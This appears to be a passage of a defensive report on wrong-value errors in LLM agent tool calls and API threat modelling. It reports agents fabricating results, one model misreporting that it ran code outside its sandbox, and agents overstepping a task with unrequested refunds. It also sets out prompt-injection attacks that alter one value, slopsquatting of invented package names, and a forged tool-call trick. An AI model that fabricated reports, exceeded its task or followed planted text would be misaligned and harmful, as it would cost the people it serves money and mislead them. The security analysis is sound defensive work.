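Task deviation, the category closest to a value error, was usually the most common. When the researchers deleted the first or last detail from the user's request, it occurred in 42% to 59% of runs, depending on the model. The models generally made up the missing detail. Deleting a detail did no harm when the request still contained the same information in another form, such as "Japanese language" when a tool needed the code "ja". Models also sometimes looked up the missing information with another tool.

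When the researchers listed the wrong parameter types in the documentation, both kinds of error rose. Specification mismatches reached 20.5% to 24% of runs, compared with no more than about 7% under any other change, and task deviation reached 49% for GPT-4o-mini. A server would reject many of the mismatched values, but it could accept the deviations.

Invented parameter names stayed below 4% under every change, and never exceeded 0.2% for GPT-4o-mini, so Xiong and colleagues attribute them mainly to the model. Missing parameters depended more on the input: ToolLLaMA left out necessary information in 22% of runs when the descriptions of required parameters were removed.

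The results for the tools' own output are harder to interpret. For GPT-4o-mini, task deviation was 18.3% to 20.2% when the researchers changed only the style or wording of the labels or added a prefix to identifiers. Changing the naming style seems unlikely to cause so many wrong values. Models can give different answers to the same input, and the published results don't include a rerun with nothing changed, so some of these differences may be ordinary variation.

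The tested models were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o-mini, ToolLLaMA-v2 and Qwen2.5-Plus, so the percentages are weak evidence about current systems. The causes are more likely to apply to them, since no model has access to a detail that the user left out.

After a real incident, investigators can't rerun events with one input changed at a time. In February 2026, an agent called Lobstar Wilde was asked for 4 SOL, the currency of the Solana blockchain, and sent about 52.4 million tokens. Observers attributed this to a misplaced decimal point, which would make it the same kind of mistake as the refund. That explanation is theirs and does not come from the developer's own post-mortem. The size of the transfer doesn't establish the cause, because an agent that misread a balance could send an equally well-formed amount.

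### Have value errors become rarer?

The best models make far fewer harmful mistakes than the best models of two years ago, at least on simple office tasks. In *WorkBench Revisited*, Styles and Miller (2026) ran 24 models through 690 tasks in a simulated workplace with a calendar, an inbox, customer records, a project board and website statistics. They compared the final state of these databases with the correct one and counted harmful side effects, such as an email to the wrong person.

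This measure counts well-formed mistakes that changed something, but it also counts actions the agent shouldn't have taken at all, so it isn't a pure measure of value errors. The models used the providers' built-in tool-calling formats, which eliminated the formatting failures common in 2024.

| Model | Completed tasks | Tasks with harmful side effects |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 61.3% | 22.3% |
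| GPT-5 | 84.3% | 13.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 94.9% | 3.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 95.5% | 2.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.2% | 2.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 97.7% | 1.9% |

Styles and Miller mainly compare against the original GPT-4 result from 2024, when the model completed 43% of tasks and caused harm in 26%. This exaggerates the progress because the benchmark has since changed. In a rerun, corrections to the tasks and scoring alone raised GPT-4's completion rate from 49% to 57%. The models in the table all took the same version of the test, so the fall from 22.3% to 1.9% is better evidence of progress.

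Several value errors have almost disappeared. In 2024, GPT-4 often sent emails to invented addresses because it copied the pattern `name@example.com` from a tool's description. Current models look up the real address, although Styles and Miller saw GPT-5.5 use an `@example` address once. The best models also no longer change the wrong calendar event or book a slot that isn't free.

They still sometimes misunderstand what a number means, as the refund agent did. One task asked whether engaged users had grown by a larger percentage than average session duration. Claude Opus 4.8 instead compared the percentage growth in users with the latest raw duration. In another task, a model was supposed to book a meeting only if a colleague had overdue work. It booked the meeting even though his unfinished tasks were due that day and so weren't overdue yet.

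In Styles and Miller's results, Claude Fable 5, the best model, failed 16 of the 690 tasks, and 13 of those failures had harmful side effects. A smaller share of GPT-4 Turbo's failures, about 58%, caused harm. These figures contradict the paper's conclusion that the strongest agents now fail "almost entirely in harmless ways". The best model causes much less harm overall because it rarely fails, but when it does fail, it usually takes a wrong action.

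Newer models weren't always safer either. GPT-5.4 caused harm in 16.8% of tasks, slightly more than the older GPT-4o at 15.1%, and Mistral Small 4 did so in 44.3%. A company that chooses a cheaper model may see little of the improvement. The results may also make every recent model look better than it is, since the tasks and answers have been public since 2024 and could have been in the training data. Real inboxes and calendars are larger and messier than the simulated ones.

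The closest setting to the refund is customer service, where *Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) measured something narrower in older models. It examined 424 conversations from τ²-bench, a test in which agents help simulated airline, retail and telecom customers. A language model judged whether the values each agent used were grounded in the conversation. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini averaged between 98.1 and 99.1 out of 100. Most of the violations it found involved procedure, such as messaging the customer and making a tool call at the same time.

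Those scores suggest that the agents rarely invented values when the conversation contained the right ones. They don't show that the agents chose the right values, since a grounded value can still be the wrong one, like the `600000` in the refund customer's order record.

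## How does the risk grow when agents make many calls?

The number of wrong refunds a shop should expect depends on its agents' error rate, how many calls they make, what happens after the server rejects a call, and whether the mistakes have a common cause. If models keep making the same mistake, an attacker can prepare for it.

### Volume

Suppose one call in 10,000 contains a value error that no check catches. This rate and the numbers of calls below are illustrative, and the rate is far lower than those in the tests described earlier. If *p* is the chance of an undetected error in one call, the expected number of errors in *n* calls is *np*. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

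| Illustrative figures | One clerk | The shop's agents |
|---|---|---|
| Calls per day | 200 | 50,000 |
| Expected errors per day | 0.02 | 5 |
| Chance of at least one error that day | 2% | 99.3% |

The clerk would make one such mistake about every 50 working days. A team of 250 clerks would make five a day, the same number as the agents, so the increase comes entirely from the number of calls. But the shop would have to pay 250 people to send that many forms, while an extra agent call costs very little.

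A count of wrong calls can also understate the damage, because an agent uses the result of one call in the next. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) compared pairs of runs on the same task. In one run of each pair, software replaced a value in the agent's first call with a wrong one that fit the schema, such as Manchester instead of London or a date 180 days off. Across 1,085 pairs and seven models, the replacement raised the share of runs that ended in error from 52.4% to 74.5%. Where the agent's calls all passed validation, the increase was 44.7 percentage points.

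Gurram also had three language models judge the same runs by comparing each answer with a short description of the task. By majority vote, the wrong value raised the error rate by only 2.5 points. A shop that relied on such a review could miss most of the harm. The agents used older models and simulated tools, and their instructions left out the tools' schemas, which partly explains why more than half the runs failed even without interference. The exact increases may not apply to current agents.

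The number of API calls agents make in practice is hard to estimate. The available figures come from companies that sell bot detection and cover web traffic. In MediaPost's *Human Traffic Slows, Automation Grows 8 Times Faster* (2026), the head of one such company, HUMAN Security, said agents made up about 2% of the online traffic it observed. Fortune (2026) reported the company's finding that traffic from agents that click links and fill in forms had grown roughly 80-fold (7,851%) in a year. According to HUMAN Security's *State of Agentic Traffic* (2026), nearly three-quarters of agent traffic came from agents that use a browser.

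DataDome, a competitor, counted 7.9 billion requests from AI agents in January and February 2026, but that count appears to include crawlers that only collect web pages. None of these figures measures agents' share of API traffic, so the 50,000 calls in the example are not an estimate for a typical shop.

### Retries

An agent can retry a call that the server has rejected. Suppose, again with illustrative figures, that agents handle 10,000 refunds. Their first call is correct in 9,600 cases, malformed in 300 and has a value error in 100. The agents then repair all 300 malformed calls, but 30% of the repairs are wrong guesses that pass validation.

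| Illustrative figures | Without retries | With retries |
|---|---|---|
| Right refunds | 9,600 | 9,810 |
| Wrong refunds | 100 | 190 |
| Rejected, no refund | 300 | 0 |

Retrying raises the success rate from 96% to 98.1% and leaves the shop with no rejected tasks, but it also nearly doubles the number of wrong refunds. It adds 90 wrong refunds for every 210 right ones, so it pays off only if a wrong refund costs less than about 2.3 times what the shop gains from a right one. If a clerk would otherwise handle the rejected tasks, each right refund saves a few minutes of the clerk's time, while the refund of $4,500 instead of $45 costs the shop $4,455.

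The 30% is an assumption, and the available studies of retries don't measure it. *Why Does Structured Output Fail?* (Verma, 2026) studied such a loop with nine models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The prompt contained the schema, and Pydantic, a Python library for checking data, validated each answer. If an answer failed, the software added the error message to the prompt and retried up to three times.

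Of 3,997 attempts, 1,126 failed. In 681 of those failures, the model had wrapped its answer in Markdown code fences. Software could remove the fences without guessing what the model meant, and 48% of those answers then passed.

Other repairs required the model to choose a new value. One schema required identifiers to begin with a letter, and a GPT-5.6 model wrote `888_7th_avenue` for a street address. It could have fixed this by writing `building_888_7th_avenue`, but nothing in the task specified that form. If another part of the system used a different identifier for the same building, the repaired value would pass validation but match no record. Verma didn't check whether the repaired values were right.

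A rejected call may also be more likely than other calls to contain a second mistake. Xiong and colleagues found that more than half of the failed runs in their experiments had several kinds of parameter failure. If a refund call has both a misspelled currency and the wrong amount, an error message about the currency gives the model no reason to reconsider the amount.

Retrying doesn't always lead agents to make up answers, however. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) tested four agents in 2,100 runs with tool faults, such as a denied permission or a truncated file. Overall, 17.3% of the runs ended with a wrong or unsupported answer that the agent presented as fact. When the fault persisted, the rate was 20.7% in runs where the agent retried a visibly failing call at most once, and 7.0% in runs where it retried three or more times. Most agents that kept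 trying eventually gave no result or reported that they couldn't get one.

The agents invented answers most often when a tool returned incomplete data without an error, which gave them no obvious reason to retry. One agent added up half the rows of a sales table and reported revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750. These results apply only indirectly to the refund example, because Kaynar and colleagues counted repeats of a call to a faulty tool, whereas the shop's tool works and the model has to change the value it sends.

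Even a correct call can do harm if the agent repeats it. A server may issue the $45 refund but fail to deliver its reply, and an agent that tries again pays the customer twice. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) reports far fewer duplicate actions when agents checked the outcome of the first call before retrying.

### Shared causes

In the volume example, each error was independent of the others. Suppose instead that a single fault occurs on one day in 10,000 and causes an error in every call that day. The average is still five errors a day, but all the errors fall on the days with the fault.

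| Illustrative figures, 50,000 calls a day | Independent errors | Shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Average errors per day | 5 | 5 |
| Errors on an ordinary day | About 5 | 0 |
| Errors on the worst day in 10,000 | About 15 | 50,000 |
| Chance of a whole year without errors | Practically zero | 96% |

If the errors were independent, the shop could set aside money for about five wrong refunds a day and rarely need much more. But if they came from the shared fault, the shop would most likely see none in a year of testing, after more than 18 million calls, and conclude that its agents were almost perfect. Most real systems probably have both kinds of error.

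The shop's agents have much more in common than clerks do, since they may all use the same model, instructions, tool descriptions and order system. If the order system stopped labelling its amounts as cents, every agent might make the same hundredfold mistake. Clerks can share a fault too, for example if their screen shows the wrong amount.

A provider can also change a model without any action by the shop. In Verma's tests, six of the nine model names didn't identify a fixed version, so the provider could have changed the model behind each of them.

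A few words in a tool description can affect most of a model's calls. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) tested whether models would reuse an idempotency key, a label that lets a server recognise a repeated request and avoid carrying it out twice. The models saw the valid key and an extra one. GPT-5.6 Luna reused the valid key in 10 of 40 decisions when the extra one was described as a "Candidate recovery key", and in 39 of 40 when it was described as an "Alternative key string". GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra reused the valid key every time.

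### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Models often make the same mistakes, so using several of them may protect a shop less than that result suggests. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models and three wrong options per question, two models that both answered incorrectly chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% by chance. On the other, with 349 models and usually nine wrong options, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

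Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. One model from Google and one from Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both missed.

Random choice is a low standard, because some wrong options would tempt almost anyone. The answer key can also be wrong. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions on which all 37 of its models were marked wrong. On seven of them, at least 36 models chose the same answer, and the paper attributes such agreement to flaws in the test.

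Newer models still show the pattern. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. Weaker models can outvote the best one even if their errors are unrelated, but this is much more likely when they tend to choose the same wrong answer. On 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right, so voting often discarded a correct answer.

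A shop that asks a second model to approve each refund therefore can't multiply the two error rates to estimate how often both will be wrong. Suppose each model gets one refund in 100 wrong. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on one refund in 10,000. If the second model shared half of the first one's errors, both would be wrong on one in 200, or 50 times as many. The leaderboard figures don't show which case is closer, because they count only questions that both models missed. However, Kim and colleagues found that models acting as judges overrated less accurate models because they marked shared mistakes as correct.

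Models are also more likely to agree on a wrong answer in a multiple-choice test, because there are only a few wrong answers. The shop's `amount` field allows a million values, so two models are less likely to pick the same wrong one by chance. Invented names are a better test of whether models repeat each other's mistakes when they can write almost anything.

### Names that an attacker can register in advance

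Programmers build software from ready-made packages, which they download from public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. A coding agent can run the install command itself and supply the package's name. If the model invents a name that nobody has registered, the command fails. But almost anyone can register an unused name, so an attacker who knows which names a model tends to invent can publish malicious code under one of them and wait for an agent to install it.

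This attack is called slopsquatting. *Slopsquatting meets dependency confusion* (2025), by one of the two developers who coined the name, traces the name to a conversation between them in April 2025 about a registry's record of failed requests. That record could reveal which nonexistent packages people were trying to install, and so which names would be most valuable to an attacker.

The attack becomes worthwhile when agents repeatedly invent the same package name. Suppose agents try to install a million packages a day and invent the name in 100 cases. If all 100 names are different and never recur, registering one of them gains the attacker nothing. But if 40 of the 100 are the same name every day, the attacker can register it for free and get 40 installations a day. The attacker can find that name by asking the model ordinary programming questions.

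*We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024) measured how often models invent package names. Sixteen models wrote 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code in response to programming questions from Stack Overflow and tasks that another model had written from descriptions of popular packages. The researchers collected package names from install commands and by asking each model which packages its code or the task required, then compared them with the registries' package lists from January 2024.

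Of 2.23 million package mentions, 19.7% referred to packages that didn't exist, with 205,474 different invented names. The average rate was 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones. Only 13.4% of the invented Python names were within two characters of a real package's name, so few looked like typing errors.

The researchers chose 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each one ten more times to see whether the name would recur. It recurred all ten times in 43% of cases and never in 39%. Most of the invented names (81%) were never produced by more than one of the models tested.

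*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) repeated the test with the same prompts on five models released between October 2025 and March 2026. The share of package mentions that were invented names ranged from 3.6% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 5.0% for GPT-5.4-mini. The best commercial model in the 2024 study also had a rate of 3.6%, so commercial models had barely improved. DeepSeek V3.2, an open model, had a rate of 4.8%, much lower than the rates of the 2024 open models. The comparison is approximate because Churilov took names from install and import statements instead of asking the models for lists.

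All five models invented 104 of the same names. These were under 5% of the 2,282 different names that Churilov found, but they accounted for about 42% of all invented mentions. An attacker could therefore ignore most invented names and still reach users of every model with a few registrations. (Earlier versions of the paper reported 127 shared names, partly because they counted some correct import statements as errors.)

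Attackers don't seem to have done this on a large scale. People registered packages under only 25 of the 2,282 names, or about 1%, within roughly six months, and Churilov found evidence of malware in one of them. Some of the others may belong to researchers or defenders. The list of shared names was accidentally public for most of that time. People registered those names no more often than the rest, but the sample was too small to rule out a moderate effect. The models also suggested at least 23 names of packages that the registries had already removed for containing malware.

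Other recent tests found higher rates. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports that eight models, including some very small ones, invented 24.7% of the Python packages they named. Adding information about real packages to the prompt reduced this to 11.5%. In *Refusing the Impossible* (2026), a user asked for help with a package that didn't exist, and 16 of 17 models treated it as real. The model with the lowest rate of invention in that study described another nonexistent package as a Microsoft product.

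These studies tested models that answered from memory, while an agent can look up a package before installing it. But a lookup shows only that the package exists. Spracklen and colleagues note that an attacker may already have registered the invented name, which would then pass the check. The same problem can arise wherever strangers can claim unused names, including web domains and email addresses. The shop's order numbers are safer in this respect because only the shop can issue them.

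### Checking and fixing at the same scale

Software can also check every call, for example by comparing each refund with the amount owed, even when there are 50,000 refunds a day and a supervisor couldn't read them all. If such a check caught 90% of value errors (another illustrative figure), undetected errors would fall from five a day to one every two days. At this volume, though, even a low rate of false alarms would create work.

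Kaynar and colleagues tested a monitor, built from a second model and ordinary code, that compared the agent's answers with the data its tools had returned. It reduced fabricated answers from 17.3% to 10.8% and raised correct ones from 45.6% to 56.3%. A check can also run while the model is still writing, as in *PackMonitor* (2026), which aims to prevent invented package names altogether.

A fault that affects every call is easier to notice than five scattered errors, because it changes the shop's daily total. If the 50,000 calls were spread evenly over 24 hours and an alarm stopped the agents after one hour, about 2,100 refunds would be wrong instead of 50,000. The shop could then correct the fault once for all its agents, for example by labelling the amounts in the order system as cents. It would still have to recover the money already paid out.

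A registry can do the same for users of every model by blocking an invented name. Churilov sent an earlier list of shared names to PyPI's security team, which found that its existing rules left 41 of the more than 100 Python names open to registration.

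## What should a threat model for an API called by agents include?

A threat model for an API that agents call should include authorized callers, which threat models for web forms mostly leave out. An agent with a valid credential (a key or token that shows what a program may do) can still send a harmful value that passes every check on the server.

### Authorised callers that can do harm

A threat model should cover authorised agents that make mistakes, like the one that refunded $4,500.00 instead of $45.00, as well as attackers. AWS's *AGENTSEC02-BP02 Validate tool inputs and outputs* warns that bad values can reach a tool through an agent's ordinary reasoning as well as from unauthorised callers. It lists validating user input but not the agent's output as a common error.

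Agents rarely seem to give themselves extra powers by mistake, at least through undocumented parameters. In *HALLPERM*, Alam, Ahad and colleagues gave 16 models tools with hidden parameters, such as one that deletes files, and tasks that seemed to need them. The models used a risky hidden parameter in six of 768 test cases (0.78%), and only three open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters did so. The paper also reports a "semantic risk" of 65.95%, which rates what the models wrote about their calls and doesn't measure how often values were wrong. In one example, a model claimed to have run code outside its restricted environment, although the call it made would have run inside it.

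Text that an agent reads may also change what it does. Suppose the customer writes that the shop's policy adds $30.00 to the refund for every late delivery. The shop has no such policy, but the agent acts on her claim and refunds $75.00. The customer has never called the API directly and may not know it exists.

Another agent may hold a credential broader than its task. Suppose the customer only asks where her parcel is. The agent needs to read one order, but the shop has given all its agents a credential that also covers refunds. The agent sees that the shop owes her $45.00 and pays it, although nobody asked for a refund and she might have preferred a replacement. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, points out that a typical permission such as `email.send` covers an action without specifying the recipient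 or the purpose. A credential can also remain valid after the agent has finished the task.

Finally, an agent may repeat a valid call in a loop. If the server checks each refund against the original payment separately, an agent can issue the $45.00 refund any number of times. Even if the server counts earlier refunds toward the limit, it stops the loop only after 133 refunds, or $5,985.00. OWASP's *Input threats* recommends limiting tool calls per agent and per session, and monitoring for runaway loops.

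### The confused deputy

The steered agent is an example of the confused deputy problem, in which someone without authority gets a program that has it to act on their behalf. The customer isn't authorised to issue refunds or decide what the shop owes her, but her message leads the agent to use its own authority to issue a refund for her. The server accepts the agent's credential and can't detect that the customer chose the amount.

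Surapani and colleagues describe a longer case. A user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, and one message contains a request for payment. The agent passes the request to a finance agent without mentioning that the user only asked for a summary. The finance agent has a payment credential, so the payment service accepts its call. The service can confirm which agent is calling, but it can't detect that the request came from a stranger's email.

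Security researchers knew about confused deputies long before language models, and the usual example was an ordinary program with more privileges than its user. Surapani and colleagues describe three ways agents differ from such programs. An agent's decision depends on the text it reads and can vary between runs. The authority behind a call is spread across users, operators and several programs. The hostile request arrives inside an email or document that the agent has a legitimate reason to read, rather than being sent directly to the program.

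They conclude that a model's output should be only one input to the decision about whether to allow an action. In the shop, the agent's call would be a proposal, and other software would decide whether the agent may issue this refund for this customer.

### Attacks that change one value

Prompt injection can make an agent take a different action or change one value in an otherwise correct call. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) gives an example of each. In the first, a user asks an agent to check a refund and move the money to a savings account, but planted text makes it pay a bill instead. In the second, a user asks an agent to pay a colleague half the cost of a team dinner, and a false "correction" changes the total. The agent uses the right tool and pays the right colleague but sends the wrong amount, so checking only the tool and recipient would not catch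 the error.

*Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of attacks on tasks that the agent is already carrying out. Its 90 cases are set in a company's internal systems, a software project and an online marketplace. In each case, the user's request specifies the basis for a decision, and text from somebody else contradicts it. In one case, which closely resembles the shop's, a buyer complains about a damaged item. The order record authorises a refund of $899.99, but the buyer presents evidence for $1,074.99.

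The planted text doesn't have to contain an instruction. It can cite a false refund policy, claim that the system can't process a smaller sum, or misstate what the displayed price includes. Zhang and colleagues therefore count text as prompt injection if it tries to influence a decision that its source has no right to determine, however it is worded. If the user had asked only for the buyer's stated reason for wanting a refund, a false claim of damage would be misinformation, not prompt injection, because the buyer is the proper source for that answer.

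Across five models, these attacks succeeded 17.0% of the time without a defence and 15.4% of the time with one that checked tool calls against a policy. The policy made little difference because the agent was using a tool that the task required, and the attack changed a value that the agent obtained during the task. Another defence, which detected and removed suspicious text, reduced the success rate to 2.4% for text that told the agent what to achieve, but only to 12.1% for text that made a false claim about the current situation, such as the size of the authorised refund.

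These rates don't show how often such an attack would work against a real shop. Each test case ensured that the agent would read the planted text and face the decision the text targeted, but a real attacker usually doesn't know what task the agent will receive. The tested models, which included Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GLM-5, also have successors.

Newer models still have this weakness, to varying degrees. *On Task, Off Track* (2026) compared attacks with a fixed goal to attacks whose goal was close to the user's task, using AgentDojo, a common test environment for prompt injection.

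| Model | Fixed goal | Close to the task, incorrect result | Close to the task, harmful result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.8% | 13.7% | 2.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.7% | 3.4% | 1.4% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.0% | 5.4% | 2.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 2.2% | 16.4% | 4.2% |

The percentages are success rates for a single attempt. With three attempts, attacks aimed at an incorrect result succeeded 32.4% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol and 7.5% of the time against Claude Opus 5. All four models resisted attacks with harmful goals better than attacks aimed at an incorrect result. This is somewhat reassuring for operators worried about dramatic attacks, but an attack that makes a refund slightly too large is closer to the "incorrect" column.

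Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Right Tool, Wrong Parameters*, report much higher rates for what they call parameter poisoning. In 144 tasks involving banking, travel, messaging and office work, planted text put the attacker's value into the call 93.06% of the time with Qwen3.6-27B and 57.64% of the time with GPT-4o. The two studies' rates aren't directly comparable because they used different models and tasks. Zhang and colleagues' requests also told the agent which source to rely on, which may explain part of the gap. If so, the shop could gain some protection by telling its agents to take refund amounts only from the order record.

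### Five questions to ask of every value

A threat model can cover all of these callers by asking the same five questions of every value in a call:

1. **Is it well-formed?** The value has the type, range and format that the schema requires.
2. **Do the business rules permit it?** The value satisfies the rules that apply to every such call, such as the rule that a refund may not exceed the payment.
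3. **Is it plausible here?** The value is a normal one for this customer, this order and this kind of request.
4. **Is it grounded?** The value comes from a source that is entitled to supply it.
5. **Is this caller authorised to use it for this task?** Somebody with the right to do so has given the agent permission for this particular action.

The fourth question has two parts, which Wang and colleagues check separately: whether the evidence supports the value and whether its source has the authority to supply it. The customer's message supports a refund of $75.00, but she has no authority over the shop's refund policy. The order record has authority, but the `600000` in it is the amount she paid, so it doesn't support a refund of that size.

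Authority also depends on the field. The customer's message is a good source for `reason` but not for `amount`, because the shop wants to know why she is asking but shouldn't rely on her for the amount. Labeling the whole message as trusted or untrusted would therefore be wrong for one of the two fields.

The table applies the questions to the four refunds above. It assumes that the shop's permission for a refund task covers one refund on the customer's order but doesn't specify the amount.

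| Question | Mistaken agent refunds $4,500.00 | Steered agent refunds $75.00 | Agent asked about a parcel refunds $45.00 | Looping agent refunds $45.00 again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-formed? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Permitted by the business rules? | Yes, it is less than the $6,000.00 paid | Yes | Yes | Yes, the total is still less than the payment |
| Plausible here? | Doubtful, it is three-quarters of the price for a late delivery | Yes | Yes | Doubtful, it repeats a recent refund |
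| Grounded? | No, the record shows $45.00 owed | No, the customer can't set the policy | Yes | Yes, if the record still shows $45.00 owed |
| Authorised for this task? | Yes | Yes | No, the task was to answer a question | No, the task allowed one refund |

All four refunds pass the first two questions, which input validation usually covers. The third raises doubts about two of them, but not about the $75.00 refund, which is unremarkable on a $6,000.00 order. The fourth question reveals both wrong amounts. It can't reveal the problem with the two $45.00 refunds, because all their values are correct and the mistake is making the call at all.

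Answering the questions also requires different information. The shop's server can answer the first two from the call and its own records. Judging plausibility requires a history of similar refunds. Checking where a value came from may require a record of what the agent read, and checking the permission requires a description of the task. None of the `refund` operation's four parameters conveys what the agent read or what its task was. A useful threat model therefore notes, for each question, which part of the system could answer it and whether that part receives the necessary information.

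### Old injection flaws in new servers

Some servers make the more basic mistake of treating text written by a model as safe to execute. SQL injection is an old example. A program inserts a value into a database command, the value itself contains part of a command, and the database runs that part too.

In 2026, Akamai, an internet infrastructure and security company, published the results of a review of about 300 official MCP servers. It found serious flaws in the servers for three database products:

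| Server | What it checked | What it missed |
|---|---|---|
| Apache Doris | The caller's identity and the start of the query | The `db_name` parameter, which could contain a whole database command |
| Apache Pinot | That the query began with the word "SELECT" | The caller's identity and the rest of the query |
| Alibaba RDS | Neither the caller nor the query | Anyone who could reach the server could read descriptions of the database's tables |

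The Doris server is the clearest example of trusting a value that should have been checked. Its developers had built a security layer that verified each user, assigned a clearance level and examined the query. But the server put one of the tool's five parameters, the database name, in front of the query without checking it. The query checker then looked only at the first part of the combined text, so an attacker with access to a connected client could run any command on the database.

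Apache fixed the Doris flaw in December 2025. StarTree, the company behind the Pinot server, added optional authentication, which makes the flaw harder to exploit but leaves the weak query check in place. Alibaba decided not to change its server. The Pinot and Alibaba cases are partly or wholly failures to check who was calling, so only the Doris case is purely about an unchecked value.

In October 2026, *Researchers Discover 253 Security Vulnerabilities Across 343 AI Agent Tools* (Divya, 2026), a report on the news site GBHackers, gave a larger count, with flaws in 118 MCP servers. The report attributes its figures to *ToFu* (Ananto, Prevost-Avenel and colleagues, 2026). There are fewer flaws than affected tools because one flaw can affect several tools on the same server.

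ToFu is a program that tests tools with hostile values. It reads a tool's description to work out what each parameter means, since a file path and a web address are both text but need different checks. It then calls the tool many times with values that fit the schema and watches what happens. If a tool promises to read files only inside one folder but opens a file elsewhere, ToFu records a flaw even though the tool returns normally. The program flagged 508 possible flaws. The researchers reviewed them by hand, rejected 103 and removed 152 duplicates, which left 253:

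| Flaw | Number |
|---|---|
| The tool returns hostile text without making it safe for the next program | 115 |
| The tool accepts a path that leads out of the permitted folder | 64 |
| The tool lets a value write false entries in a log | 58 |
| The tool contacts a network address it shouldn't | 7 |
| The tool sends out data it shouldn't | 5 |
| The tool runs a command hidden in a value | 3 |
| The tool leaves a temporary file behind | 1 |

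The article's examples include hidden commands and leaked data, which together account for 8 of the 253 flaws, but omit the largest group. Many flaws in that group do harm only if another program later treats the returned text as code. The path flaws do harm more directly. During the tests, one server deleted files outside its own folder on the researchers' computer, and another followed a path outside the notes collection it was supposed to manage.

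The 118 servers are 43% of the 273 in the final test, but that share isn't an estimate for MCP servers in general. The researchers started with 13,875 records and kept popular projects, written in one of two programming languages, that they could install and run. Servers that needed a password or an outside service were often excluded.

Ananto and colleagues also fed the hostile values to the tools directly, so their count doesn't measure how often an attacker could get a model to write such values. They did demonstrate one way to do this. An attacker writes text in the format of a tool call, choosing the tool and every value, and asks the model to repeat the text exactly. Six widely used agent frameworks treated the repeated text as a real call and carried it out.

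### What official guidance asks for

Official guidance covers the first two questions most thoroughly. The MCP specification includes the rules on validating and displaying tool inputs described earlier, but Akamai notes that it leaves developers to decide how clients prove their identity, how the server stores and uses credentials, and what the server may do in the database behind it. As a result, two servers that follow the protocol can protect the same data very differently.

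AWS recommends checks at several points. Constrained decoding limits what the model can write, and the tool's own code then validates the values against a schema. This second check also covers anything that depends on how fields relate, on outside records or on facts the model can't know. A gateway in front of the tool applies business rules, such as a maximum amount, and a further check tests logical conditions, such as whether the start date comes before the end date. AWS also recommends an alarm for unusually high numbers of rejected calls, which may indicate an attack or a misconfigured parameter.

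The mistaken refund could pass all of these checks, including any spending limit above $4,500. AWS's advice about outside records would cover comparing the refund with the sum owed, but a developer has to realise that this comparison is necessary.

OWASP pays more attention to what agents do over time. It recommends limits on calls, with tighter ones for agents that handle untrusted content, and a log of each tool call with its arguments, the identity behind it and whether a person approved it. It also suggests watching for sensitive operations that occur after an agent retrieves outside content. From such a log, the shop could see that a $75.00 refund came soon after a customer's message. This wouldn't prove that the message supplied the amount, but an investigator would know to check it.

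The three documents mostly complement each other. MCP sets a minimum for every server, AWS describes where to put the checks, and OWASP adds limits and records for a whole session. An organization that followed all three would still have to decide which sources may supply each field and what each task permits an agent to do, because general guidance can't settle those questions.

### Does "never trust the client" already cover this?

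A sceptic could say that an agent is just another client, and developers have long followed the rule that a server should never trust the client. PortSwigger's *MCP server vulnerabilities*, a training page from a maker of security-testing software, supports this view by describing an MCP server as a web API that accepts requests from any client able to send them and has the same vulnerabilities as any other API. Surapani and colleagues likewise acknowledge that none of the security principles in their review is new.

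The old rule covers a great deal. A server that followed it would have checked `db_name`, kept file paths inside the permitted folder and asked callers to prove their identity. It would also avoid a mistake PortSwigger describes, in which a server hides a tool from some users but still runs it if they call it. This is much like putting a check in the browser but not on the server.

The rule can even prevent the mistaken refund, because the server already holds the correct value. For such a field, developers only need to apply the existing rule to a comparison that they used to leave to a clerk.

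The rule helps less when the server has no record of the right answer. Suppose a bank's customer pays somebody for the first time. The bank can check that the account exists, that she has enough money and that the request came from her software. It may have no record of whom she intended to pay, so it treats the account number as her choice. That is reasonable if she typed the number herself. If an agent supplied it, the number is evidence only of what the model wrote, and the model may have taken it from a forged invoice.

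Distrusting the client more doesn't solve this, because the bank has nothing else to compare the number with. It needs more information, such as where the number came from or confirmation from the customer. The smart lock described earlier had the same problem, because the user had never chosen any hours.

People also make mistakes through legitimate software, and fraudsters deceive clerks as well as agents. A clerk who believed the false late-delivery policy would be a confused deputy too, so these threats arguably belonged in the old threat models. But the clerk's judgment and slow pace gave shops a partial defence, which they lose when an agent calls the API.

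Surapani and colleagues argue that agents present a new combination of conditions. The program that chooses the action is unpredictable, works for several parties at once, may discover new tools while it runs, has to infer permissions from ordinary language, and can be influenced by untrusted text. Developers have dealt with some of these conditions separately, but the review found no existing mechanism that addresses them all.

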